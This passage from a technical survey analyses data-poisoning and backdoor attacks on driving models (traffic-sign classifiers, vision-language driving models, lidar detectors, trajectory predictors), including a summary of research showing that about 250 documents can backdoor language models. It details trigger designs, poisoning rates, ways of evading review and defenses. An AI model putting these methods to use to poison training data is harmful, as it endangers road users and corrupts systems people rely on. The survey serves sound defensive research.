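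The attack worked less well outdoors than the digital results suggest. The team mounted a sign on a tripod and tested distances of one to four metres. By day, the pattern was not clearly visible at three or four metres, so there is no daytime success rate for those distances. At night, success at four metres ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, depending on the angle. The lamp seems to be the limit rather than the camera, because Wu and colleagues attribute the poor daytime results to the spread of the ultraviolet beam. The attacker would still have to stand close to the sign with a lamp as the car approached. The tests also do not show whether a camera could detect the glow from 15 metres, roughly the distance at which a car at 30 miles an hour has to start braking.

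Some triggers require no preparation at the roadside. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor in an object detector that responds to a person holding an umbrella overhead. Because this is a common sight, the backdoor could activate without the attacker nearby, but the attacker would have little control over when and where.

### Driving models that answer questions

Some developers want to use vision-language models in vehicles because these models can describe a scene, answer questions about it and suggest what to do. Since the models take in text as well as pictures, an attacker can also hide a trigger in the text.

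Wang, Liang and colleagues poisoned DriveLM-nuScenes, a set of questions and answers about the driving scenes in nuScenes. They used an image generator to add graffiti to walls in the pictures, and translated the accompanying questions, for example from English into Chinese. They wanted the model to give the attacker's output only when the graffiti and the translated question appeared together. The model gave that output in every triggered test case when 10 per cent of the data was poisoned, and in three-quarters of them when 2.5 per cent was.

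Most of this effect came from the translation. The team also trained models with only one of the two triggers and averaged the results over three poisoning rates.

| Trigger | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Translated question only | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Both | 86.7% | 90.0% |

Graffiti alone would therefore be a poor way to attack a passing car. To use the full attack, an attacker would also have to control the language of the question or wait for a passenger to ask in Chinese. The success rates at each poisoning rate are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests that the team used only about 20 triggered test cases, so small differences between the methods mean little.

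The paper also reports that poisoning improved the model's ordinary answers, but the scores were mixed. BLEU-1, which measures how many words of an answer also occur in a reference answer, improved, and the smaller model's average rose from 62.0 to 64.4. ROUGE-L and CIDEr, two other measures of similarity to the reference answers, fell slightly in both models. These scores compare wording and do not show whether the advice was safe.

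*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a *world model*, a different kind of driving model that predicts the next frames of a video. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a mix of clean and poisoned clips. When the trigger appears in the preceding frames, a rider disappears from the predicted frames, and a planner that relies on the prediction may fail to avoid the rider.

### Lanes and lidar

Backdoors also work against other parts of perception. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes a poisoned lane detector that responds to traffic cones. The team took 100 photographs with cones on four closed roads, by day and by night, and the attack succeeded in 57 per cent of them. The success rate was lower than in simulation, and simulated rain, blur and occlusion reduced it to between 45 and 49 per cent. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section,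 demonstrated backdoors in lidar-based detectors.

### How many images an attacker needs

GTSRB has 39,209 training images, so 1 per cent is about 392 images and 5 per cent is about 1,960. With decoys, the chipped-paint attack would take about 3,920.

One person could photograph enough signs for the smaller figures. GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, so 392 images correspond to about 13 signs and 1,960 to about 65, which a driver with a dashcam could film in a day or two. Getting the images into a dataset is harder. GTSRB is a finished benchmark that takes no contributions. One per cent of the Mapillary sign dataset would be 1,000 images, and the dataset's selection rules make it unlikely that so many would come from a single volunteer.

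The false labels are a bigger obstacle, because Mapillary's volunteers do not control them. Paid annotators do, and each could handle enough images, since Mapillary's 15 annotators labelled about 52,000 pictures, or some 3,500 each. But an annotator normally cannot edit the pictures, and a second person saw each sign. Publishing an altered copy of a dataset avoids both problems. With a trigger that already occurs in the pictures, such as chipped paint or an umbrella, a dishonest annotator would only have to mislabel the images that contain it. Other attacks keep the correct labels and so do not face the labelling obstacle.

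These calculations assume that the attacker needs a certain share of the data. If a fixed number of images were enough, a larger dataset would offer no extra protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this to be roughly true for language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

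The number of poisoned examples needed varies by task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a language model that operates software tools. No run produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 per cent of the data, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. As in the work by Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

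If 250 images were enough for a sign classifier, they would make up 0.6 per cent of GTSRB but only 0.025 per cent of a collection of one million. Researchers have only partly tested the idea for vision, and the results conflict.

The closest test, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), supports it. The paper examines models that learn to match pictures with captions, using a dataset of three million examples. When the team shrank the dataset but kept the number of poisoned examples the same, the attack's success rate hardly changed, except that with only 75 poisoned examples it did change once the dataset exceeded one million examples.

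*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), by contrast, reports that an attack using 12,000 poisoned images became less effective as the image-classification dataset grew. Its success rate fell from 99.7 per cent to 91.8 and then 47.3 per cent, while that of a simpler attack fell from almost 100 per cent to almost zero. But the number of classes also grew, from about 2,000 to 6,000, and the attack was designed to work for all of them, so the number of poisoned images per class fell from six to two. An attacker who only wants stop signs to be classified as speed limit signs would not have to divide the poisoned images among so many classes.

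Other image experiments vary the poisoning rate within a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned images change together. In *CIS-BA*, attack success levelled off once the poisoning rate exceeded 0.9 per cent. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three image triggers worked almost every time in a general vision-language model when half the data was poisoned, but never when 0.1 per cent was.

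The best available comparison for traffic signs comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested their fluorescent trigger at four poisoning rates on three datasets with the same type of network.

| Poisoning rate | GTSRB | Chinese collection | BelgiumTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.1% | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| 2% | 92.7% | 92.5% | 19.2% |
| 5% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| 10% | 97.2% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

BelgiumTS is much smaller than GTSRB, so 1 per cent of it is far fewer images. The attack's low success rates on BelgiumTS at 1 and 2 per cent poisoning fit the idea that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. But the Chinese collection is also small, and the attack worked there in almost three-quarters of cases at the lowest poisoning rate. The datasets also differ in their signs, classes and image quality, any of which could affect how easily a model learns the trigger. None of these experiments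 kept the number of poisoned images constant while adding clean ones, so they cannot show whether a larger training set would protect a sign classifier.

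## Altered images and lidar scans that keep their correct labels

Most of the attacks on stop-sign images depend on false labels, which are the easiest part of an attack to find. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000. They trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss of every image in the larger set. A false label tends to produce a high loss because the classifier gives it a low probability. The 300 images with the highest losses included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. About 80 poisoned images would remain, but a reviewer who finds 20 mislabelled images with the same odd mark has good reason to distrust the whole batch.

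Keeping the correct labels leaves no labelling errors to find, but it makes a backdoor harder to plant. When Turner and colleagues added a trigger, a mark in the corner of the picture, to correctly labelled images of the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of those images altered, the success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one class. If a model can already recognise a bird, training does little to make it rely on the mark. The team therefore distorted the images slightly before adding the mark, which made them harder to recognise and led the model to rely on the mark.

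### Noise that leaves the model nothing to learn

*Error-minimising noise* began as a privacy tool. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people post photographs that companies could not use to train face-recognition models. Their method adds a faint pattern to each picture, which it finds by solving two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

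Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the added noise and f the model with parameters θ. The limit ε keeps the noise faint. The outer problem is ordinary training. The inner problem is to find the noise that makes the correct label easiest to predict, so both problems lower the same loss. In the general poisoning problem described earlier, the attacker instead tries to raise the model's loss on clean images.

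Noise that makes training easier is harmful because a model learns from its errors. If the noise alone is enough to predict the label, the loss drops almost to zero and training stops changing the parameters, although the model has learned little about the object. Ordinary pictures do not contain the noise, so the model has almost no basis for classifying them. In one version of the method, every image in a class gets the same pattern, which identifies the label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, this version reduced a model's accuracy from 95.0 to 16.4 per cent.

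Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to traffic signs. When every training image was altered, the strongest noise they tried cut accuracy on clean GTSRB images from 99.90 to 10.6 per cent, and on a Chinese collection from 98.56 to 25.18 per cent. This noise was slightly visible. The weakest noise was barely visible and left accuracy at 52.10 per cent on GTSRB and 70.26 per cent on the Chinese collection.

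The attack lost most of its effect when the team left about 1,570 of the GTSRB training images clean. With noise on the other 95 per cent, accuracy was above 90 per cent.

The team's data split may have exaggerated this recovery. Its training and test sets add up to 39,209 images, exactly the size of GTSRB's official training set, so the test images seem to come from that set. If the team split GTSRB's 30 similar pictures of each physical sign at random, about seven in ten signs would have had at least one clean picture in the training data, and the model could have recognised near-copies of it in the test. But Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10, which has no such series of pictures. With noise on 80 per cent of the images, their model reached 87.2 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the 84.3 per cent of a model trained only on the clean 20 per cent.

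These results suggest that altered images do little harm if the model also trains on enough clean ones. Including them has almost the same effect as leaving them out, so a contributor who controls 1 per cent of a collection would reduce the developer's useful data by about 1 per cent. The attack suits someone who controls the whole training set, for example by publishing an altered copy of a benchmark.

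A contributor who supplies only a small share of a dataset could still do damage by altering every picture of one class. When Huang and colleagues added noise only to the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, the model misclassified almost all clean birds but still recognised the other classes. In a face-recognition test, they altered the pictures of 50 people out of 10,575. The model recognised those 50 people in 16 per cent of clean pictures and everyone else in 86 per cent.

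This matters most for rare signs. The Chinese training set has 3,336 images in 58 classes, an average of 58 images per class, and one person could supply that many pictures of an unusual sign. Stop signs are probably too common for one person to supply enough. Neither team tested an attack limited to a single class of traffic sign. A developer could notice such an attack by checking accuracy for each class on clean images.

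### Repairing the model and detecting the noise

Hapuarachchi and colleagues repaired the poisoned models by changing the colours of the training images, which disrupts the noise but leaves the signs recognisable. Their procedure picks one of three changes at random: converting the images to grey, shifting their brightness and hue, or inverting their colours. It then trains a model on the changed images and measures its accuracy on clean ones. If the accuracy is too low, it adds another changed copy of the data and trains again.

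The team compared this with *adversarial training*, a slower method that trains the model on correctly labeled images altered to maximize its errors.

| Noise on every GTSRB training image | Ordinary training | Training with colour changes | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 52.10% | 99.86% | 98.93% |
| Medium | 22.38% | 99.59% | 98.87% |
| Strongest | 10.6% | 96.05% | 91.52% |

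Conversion to grey was enough against the two weaker kinds of noise, while the strongest required all three changes.

The procedure needs a set of clean images to determine when to stop, and the team used 7,842. Training with a fifth as many clean images had already raised accuracy above 90 per cent, so a developer with such a set could probably weaken the attack just as well by training on part of it. The team also measured final accuracy on the same 7,842 images, which may make the repair look slightly better than it is.

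An attacker could also adapt the noise to the defence. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training defeats the original noise, then presents a new kind designed to withstand that training. Hapuarachchi and colleagues did not test their repair against noise designed to withstand a change of colour.

Their detector is a small neural network that classifies each image as clean or poisoned. It correctly classified 99.11 to 99.97 per cent of the test images, depending on the strength of the noise. But it had been trained on thousands of examples of the same attack, which a developer facing an unknown attacker would not have. Poisoned images also made up half of the test set. If only 1 per cent of images were poisoned, and the detector misclassified 0.89 per cent of each kind, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

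### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Most image classifiers accept pictures of only one size, so the training software shrinks larger ones first. The simplest method, *nearest-neighbour scaling*, copies single pixels at regular intervals and discards the rest. Shrinking a picture from 800 × 800 to 64 × 64 pixels this way uses 4,096 of its 640,000 pixels, or 0.64 per cent. Anyone who changes only those pixels can control what the small picture shows, while the large one looks almost the same. *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, traces the weakness to scaling methods that give most of the weight to a few pixels.

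An attacker looks for the smallest change Δ to an original picture S that turns the shrunken version into another picture T:

minimise ‖Δ‖², such that ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖ ≤ ε.

The value ε is the error the attacker will accept in the small picture. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) proposed using this technique to hide poison in training data, because a reviewer normally looks at the large picture while the model learns from the small one.

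Reif, Stolz and colleagues (2025), from Radboud University and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested the idea on GTSRB in *The Image Scaling Attack*. In one experiment, they altered every picture of a priority-road sign so that it showed a give-way sign when shrunk, and every picture of a give-way sign so that it showed a priority-road sign. The labels matched the full-size pictures. On unaltered test images, the trained model mistook priority-road signs for give-way signs in 98.4 per cent of cases and made the opposite mistake in 99.6 per cent.

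This attack would be hard to carry out unnoticed. The attacker had to control every picture in both classes, and the model's overall accuracy fell from 97.1 to 84.9 per cent. A test on clean images would show that the model almost never recognised either sign.

The team's other attack with correct labels needs far fewer images. The team hid a green rectangle in some images of 100 km/h speed limit signs, so that it appeared only after the images were shrunk. The model learned to associate green rectangles with that speed limit and applied this association to other signs.

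| Altered share of 100 km/h images | Share of all training images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.17% | 22.9% |
| 10% | 0.33% | 79.3% |
| 30% | 0.99% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 1.65% | 99.8% |

Attack success is the share of test images with the rectangle that the model classified as showing a 100 km/h limit. A few of these images really did show a 100 km/h limit, which explains the clean model's 3.3 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 95 per cent throughout.

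The success rates are much higher than those of Turner and colleagues, who also added a trigger to correctly labelled images. The choice of trigger may explain the difference, since green is rare on the German signs in the dataset and a green rectangle may be particularly easy to learn. Scaling does not explain the difference, because it only hides the rectangle from reviewers.

Reif and colleagues also put real stickers on signs, and the poisoned models misclassified the signs. The green sticker was harder to use than the yellow one from an experiment with false labels, because its shade and position had to closely match those in the training images. The team does not report how many signs or photographs they tried.

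The attacker has to know which pixels will remain after the image is shrunk, which depends on the scaling method and the image's size before and after. The DLR team fixed the starting size by enlarging all its images to 800 × 800 pixels before altering them. An attacker who contributes street photographs would have to guess the position and size of the box that somebody else later draws around the sign, because the software shrinks only the part inside it.

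Developers can also prevent the attack without detecting altered pictures by using *area scaling*, which sets each new pixel to the average of all the old pixels in a block. In the example above, each block contains about 156 pixels, so changing one from black to white alters the average by less than 1 per cent of the brightness range. To change the small picture, an attacker would have to alter so many pixels that the large one would look wrong too.

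*The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification* (Reif, 2024), a longer report on the same research, lists area scaling and the Pillow image library as safe choices. But Pillow offers several scaling methods, and the DLR experiments used its nearest-neighbour option, so a developer has to choose the method as well as the library. Averaging takes more computing time and can blur the picture. Reif also mentions repairing the vulnerable pixels from their neighbours and cropping pictures before shrinking them, which usually changes the pixels that the software selects.

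Detection is less reliable. An altered picture often has irregular peaks in its frequency spectrum, a measure of how much fine and coarse detail it contains, but Reif and colleagues found similar irregularities in harmless pictures that had already been shrunk once. A dataset publisher may still want to search for altered pictures because it cannot control which scaling method its users choose.

### Lidar objects with half their points missing

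Lidar produces a *point cloud*, a set of points in three-dimensional space that mark where the laser pulses hit something. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, July 2026) examines what happens when somebody removes points from training objects but keeps the objects' labels. It focuses particularly on developers who enlarge a small dataset with computer-generated examples, since earlier research had suggested that this weakens poisoning attacks.

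The team used ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed objects that includes household items such as chairs and tables, rather than data from roads. They trained a classifier to tell apart two classes of object, which the paper does not name. Each class had 1,500 training objects and 300 test objects. For the attack, the team randomly deleted half of the points from objects in one class, with poisoning rates of up to 40 per cent.

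In a second experiment, the researchers first trained a generative network, which learns to produce new objects similar to its training examples, on the poisoned objects. The classifier then learned the attacked class from the generated objects. The training sets were the same size in both experiments.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, original objects | Attack success, generated objects |
|---|---|---|
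| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

The paper defines attack success as

(missed objects after the attack − missed objects before it) ÷ all test objects × 100.

Only objects of the attacked class count as missed, but the formula divides by the test objects of both classes, so the highest possible value is about 50 per cent. 17.6 per cent of the 600 test objects is about 106, which means the classifier missed an additional 35 per cent of the 300 objects it was supposed to find. With the original objects, the 5.8 per cent corresponds to about 12 per cent of the objects it was supposed to find. These figures cannot be compared with the success rate of a backdoor, because the attack has no trigger and does not aim for a particular wrong answer.

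Lazrag and colleagues conclude that generated data can amplify poison instead of diluting it. They suggest that the generator reinforces features that clean and poisoned objects share. It might also learn a blend of whole and damaged shapes and so produce many objects that look slightly damaged. The study covers only one generator, one classifier and one pair of classes, too few to show that generated data generally makes poisoning worse.

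It is also unclear whether the result would apply to road scans. Real lidar returns fewer points from distant or partly hidden objects, so a road dataset already contains many sparse cars and pedestrians with correct labels. Deleting points from some nearby objects might add little that is new to the training data.

The team then estimated how the missed objects would affect a vehicle. It drew a network linking parts of the system, such as sensors and training data, to functions such as pedestrian detection, and linking those functions to processes such as decision making. Each link has a weight that determines how much of a disruption passes along it. Using the attack success rate as the input, the team estimated that the effect on decision making at 40 per cent poisoning was 4 per cent with the original objects and 13 per cent with generated ones.

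The team set the weights between functions and processes by hand, using its own knowledge of vehicles. It derived the weights between parts of the system from nuScenes, but used none of that dataset's lidar scans in the experiment. In most of the published cases, the estimated effect is roughly three-quarters of the attack success rate, so it mainly reflects the chosen weights. The success rate also depends on the unusual formula, and dividing by the 300 objects of the attacked class would have doubled the rate. The 13 per cent figure is therefore not a measured rate of wrong decisions or accidents.

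### Photographs of defaced stop signs

A contributor might also try to confuse a model with real photographs of stop signs covered in stickers, graffiti or dirt, but if these are labelled "stop", they are more likely to help it. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability p of 99 per cent for a plain stop sign but only 20 per cent for a stickered one. With the loss −ln p, the plain sign contributes 0.01 and the stickered one 1.61. Training therefore concentrates on the stickered sign, and the model learns to rely on whatever remains visible, such as the red colour, the outline or some of the letters.

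Researchers use the same effect as a defence. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) trained a classifier on American signs partly covered by small rectangles. A computer chose each rectangle's position and pattern to confuse the classifier as much as possible, but the labels stayed correct. The team then tested the model with an evasion attack it had not been specifically trained to resist, simulated stickers on 40 stop signs. The model still recognised more than 90 per cent of them. The best model from conventional adversarial training, which spreads faint changes over the whole picture, recognised fewer than half under strong attacks.

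The protection lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 98.7 to about 95 per cent across all 16 classes, and the model recognised every clean stop sign. The stickers existed only in digital images, so the test did not cover changes in distance and viewing angle.

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), Irshad, Lee and colleagues trained a generative network on photographs of damaged and undamaged signs, then used it to add natural-looking cracks, rust, fading and peeling paint to training images. A classifier trained without this damage recognised 90.1 per cent of real damaged signs, and one trained with it recognised 95.4 per cent. A simpler method, adding common image faults at random, achieved more than half of this gain, raising accuracy to 93.4 per cent.

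Training on damaged signs only partly protected the model against damage designed to deceive it. Accuracy under such an attack rose from 4.6 to 50.7 per cent on one dataset and from 1.3 to 36.4 per cent on another. Accuracy on clean signs rose from 96.5 to 98.0 per cent on the first dataset and stayed at 99.6 per cent on the second.

These experiments used varied damage on many kinds of sign. If a contributor supplied only stop signs with one distinctive sticker, the model could learn that the sticker means "stop", just as the DLR model learned to associate a green rectangle with a speed limit. It might then mistake other signs with the sticker for stop signs and brake unnecessarily, but it would become more likely to recognise a stop sign with the sticker. To make cars miss stop signs, the contributor would have to supply signs of another class with the same sticker, such as correctly labelled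 speed-limit signs. A sign painted over beyond recognition might also teach the model something false, because the model could learn only from the post or the surroundings.

In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) showed in a driving simulator that correctly labelled images can teach a classifier a false rule. They placed electronic billboards beside traffic lights in a simulated town, and the billboards always showed a particular animal for each colour of light. A classifier retrained in that town learned to use the animals as well as the lights. When the team then swapped the pictures, accuracy fell from 98 to 77 per cent with billboards at three of the town's 37 lights, and to 34 per cent with billboards at all of them.

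Ordinary stickers and graffiti appear on many kinds of sign, so they don't predict any particular label. If a developer notices that one mark appears almost only on stop signs, they can add correctly labelled pictures of other signs with the same mark.

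## Falsified vehicle movements in the training of prediction and driving models

A prediction model learns from the recorded paths themselves, so a falsified path has no separate label that could show it is false, and it may still look like ordinary driving.

### Displacement errors

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, describe the forecasting task in its usual form. For each vehicle, the model receives the last O recorded positions,

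X = {(x, y) at steps t − O + 1, ..., t},

and predicts the next T positions,

Y = {(x, y) at steps t + 1, ..., t + T}.

The model also receives the paths of nearby vehicles and a map of the lanes. On nuScenes, it predicts six seconds of movement from two seconds of observation, with two positions per second. On the first version of Argoverse, it predicts three seconds of movement from two seconds of observation, with ten positions per second.

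Two *displacement errors* measure how far a forecast is from the recorded path. Let (x̂, ŷ) be the forecast position and (x, y) the recorded one, and number the forecast steps from 1 to T. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

ADE = (1/T) × Σ √((x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²), summed over i = 1, ..., T,

FDE = √((x̂_T − x_T)² + (ŷ_T − y_T)²).

A forecast that is 1, 2 and 6 metres off at three successive steps has an ADE of 3 metres and an FDE of 6 metres.

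A car approaching a junction could turn or go straight on, so many models output several possible paths. Researchers evaluate these models with minADE and minFDE, which count only the best of the k most likely paths. These metrics do not penalise a model for predicting a reasonable path that the driver did not take, but they can also hide poisoning. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attack which changes only the other paths does not affect the score on clean data.

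The recorded positions also contain errors. A recording car measures its own position fairly precisely with satellite navigation and motion sensors, but it has to estimate the positions of other vehicles from lidar, cameras and tracking software. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) explains that displacement error therefore combines measurement errors with the model's mistakes, and that public datasets offer no way to separate the two. Falsified test data would make this problem worse, because a model would score better by reproducing the false paths.

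### Impossible paths and misleading ones

A crude falsehood breaks the laws of physics or contradicts the map. The car jumps sideways, drives through a building or reaches an absurd speed. Software can find many such records from three successive positions, recorded dt seconds apart:

speed = (x(t + dt) − x(t − dt)) / 2dt,

acceleration = (x(t + dt) − 2x(t) + x(t − dt)) / dt².

For example, if a car moves 10 metres in a tenth of a second, its speed is 360 km/h, and the software can reject the record.

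Misleading data passes these tests. For example, an attacker could edit 5 per cent of the scenes so that whenever a car brakes in a certain place, the car in front of it turns right. Drivers often brake and turn, so each path is possible. Only the connection between them is false, and a reviewer would have to compare many scenes to notice it.

Even crudely falsified movements may not stand out, because datasets that nobody has tampered with also contain impossible paths. Yao found vehicles that jumped to implausible places between frames because something had hidden them from the sensors or the tracking software had confused two vehicles. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a high rate of physically infeasible movement in the recorded paths of Argoverse 2. On this dataset, 89.1 per cent of forecasts from the existing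 prediction model HPTR contained at least one infeasible step. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) shows failed annotations of the recording car's own path in nuScenes, which several of the poisoning experiments use.

Cleaning methods detect paths that do not resemble the movement of a vehicle. Yao used a smoother, an algorithm that processes each path forwards and backwards to estimate the most plausible movement, which exposes positions that do not fit. *ScenePilot-4K* describes a filter that checks how far a car moved, the shape of its path and how smoothly its motion changed. Neither method would reject a falsified path that obeys the same physics as a real one.

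Comparing a dataset with independent recordings can reveal unusual behaviour as well as impossible movement, but the cause may remain unclear. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares Waymo's data with separately collected records of everyday traffic and reports differences that remain after correcting for measurement error. The two sources also differ in their roads, recording periods and sensors, any of which could explain part of the gap.

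### Errors in the NGSIM highway data

Unrealistic records can remain in a public dataset for a long time without anyone intending harm, as they did in the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) data. This US Department of Transportation programme filmed traffic from tall buildings in California in the early 2000s and used software to extract each vehicle's path. One of its best-known sets covers about 500 metres of Interstate 80 (I-80) in Emeryville, which seven cameras filmed in April 2005.

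Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, found that two-thirds of all accelerations in an early prototype dataset were beyond ±3 m/s². One driver appeared to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In the later I-80 and US-101 datasets, that share was about 10 per cent, but the speeds tended to cluster at the same values across drivers.

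Small errors in position are enough to produce wild accelerations. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the formula for acceleration turns it into an error of

√6 × σ / dt².

With ten positions per second, dt² is 0.01 s², so a one-centimetre error in position becomes an error of about 2.4 m/s² in acceleration. Thiemann and colleagues therefore smoothed the data before using it, and smoothed the accelerations most heavily.

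Other researchers found errors that are harder to explain as noise. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps between cars, and vehicles that jump forwards, backwards or sideways. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which presents drone recordings of German motorways, adds to this list collisions that never happened.

By then NGSIM had become the standard source for research on how drivers follow one another. *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) concluded that no amount of cleaning or interpolation could correct its errors. Coifman and Li went back to the original video and later identified one of the causes. *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (Coifman and Li, 2024) explains that the NGSIM team had assumed each camera's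 view began exactly where the previous one ended. But almost all the neighbouring views on I-80 overlapped slightly, so the data counted a short piece of road twice and vehicles seemed to speed up at the boundary. Coifman and Li first described the overlap in 2022, 17 years after the recording.

They then traced the vehicles again by hand for the first of the three I-80 periods. The new version contains 23 per cent more vehicles, mainly because the original left out those already on the road when the period began or still there when it ended. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data* page still offers the original data for download.

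Filtering by acceleration is of limited use on data like this. A rule that rejected every acceleration beyond ±3 m/s² would remove most of the prototype set, and a looser rule would let through false records that resemble the unintentional errors. The camera errors are clearly visible in a graph of median speed at each point along the road, which has a peak near each boundary. An attacker who altered vehicles at scattered points would not produce such peaks.

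Researchers have used NGSIM mostly to study traffic flow, so its errors do not show that any driving system learned from bad data. However, in their work on poisoning, Chen and colleagues used it as their sample of real driving when they assessed how stealthy their triggers were.

### Another car's manoeuvre as a trigger

Messaoud and colleagues tested how well a prediction model learns a false connection between one vehicle's movement, the trigger, and another vehicle's future path. Their attacker can alter part of the training data but cannot control the training. Later, the attacker drives the trigger manoeuvre near the victim's car, which makes a wrong forecast for some other vehicle and may plan around that forecast. The attacker must be able to drive the manoeuvre safely, but the false forecast only has to look reasonable.

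The team poisoned nuScenes, which provides 32,186 training examples for this task, and trained a prediction model called Autobot. It tried four kinds of trigger:

- *Spatial*: a vehicle is in a certain position ahead of or behind the target.
- *Temporal*: a vehicle performs a certain manoeuvre, such as braking, anywhere near the target.
- *Behavioural*: a second vehicle copies the movements of another.
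- *Composite*: a vehicle performs a certain manoeuvre in a certain position.

In the first tests, the false future was always a braking manoeuvre. The team measured success by the distance between the model's forecast and this false path, so a low error on triggered scenes means the attack worked. For comparison, the unpoisoned model had an ADE of 3.5 metres on ordinary scenes when it gave a single forecast.

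Triggers based only on a car's position worked badly. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the forecasts were on average 5.6 to 5.9 metres from the false path. At 30 per cent, that distance fell to about 3.4 metres, but the triggers also raised the model's error on ordinary scenes to 3.9 metres. Cars in ordinary traffic are often in the chosen position without the false outcome following, so the training data contains contradictory examples.

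Braking in a random position was no easier to learn. At 30 per cent poisoning, the error on the false path was 4.1 metres, and the error on ordinary scenes rose above 5 metres, an increase that a developer would probably notice. A fixed sequence of slowing, speeding up and slowing again did better because it was rare in the dataset. The behavioural trigger worked best of the first three kinds, but it requires two cars to coordinate their movements.

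The composite trigger worked about as well with only one car. At 5 per cent poisoning, the model predicted the false braking path about as accurately as it predicted ordinary traffic, and its error on ordinary scenes rose by less than a metre. In triggered scenes, the average distance between the predicted path and the vehicle's true path rose from 3.5 to 6.7 metres, and the final distance from 8.1 to 16.4 metres. When the false path was a right turn, the average rose only to 4.6 metres.

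The trigger car could even be behind the target vehicle. Drivers respond mainly to what is in front of them, so a car behind should have little influence on the forecast. The model still relied on the trigger car because that car was predictive of the target vehicle's recorded movement in the training data.

Five per cent of nuScenes is about 1,600 examples, or roughly ten minutes of recording, since each 20-second scene yields about 50 examples. A contributor could record that much, but Motional accepts no uploads. A dishonest labeller would have to draw boxes around a braking car that does not appear in the camera images or lidar scans, and get them past Motional's checks. An attacker would have a better chance with an altered copy that contains only the extracted paths, because its users could not compare the paths with the sensor data.

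### A hard stop that looks plausible

Messaoud and colleagues gave the braking car a constant deceleration that brings it to a halt in t′ seconds. If it starts at speed v₀, the deceleration is v₀/t′, and the distance it has covered by time t is

v₀t − ½(v₀/t′)t² = v₀(t − t²/2t′).

The team set t′ to two seconds, the length of the observed path. For a car at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, the formula gives these values:

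| Time | Distance covered | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 15 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 6.6 m | 11.25 m/s |
| 1 s | 11.3 m | 7.5 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 14.1 m | 3.75 m/s |
| 2 s | 15 m | 0 m/s |

The car brakes at a constant 7.5 m/s² and stops after 15 metres. This is an emergency stop, but a car with good tyres on a dry road can brake at roughly 8 to 10 m/s², so a check based on physical limits may accept it. A limit of 3 m/s² would flag it, but it would also flag every real emergency stop in the data, and a driving system particularly needs to learn from those.

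The formula produces less convincing braking at higher speeds. A car at 25 m/s would have to brake at 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can manage. The attacker could avoid this by allowing more time for braking or, as the team suggests, by recording a real manoeuvre and inserting it into the data.

### Off-road checks, masking and clustering

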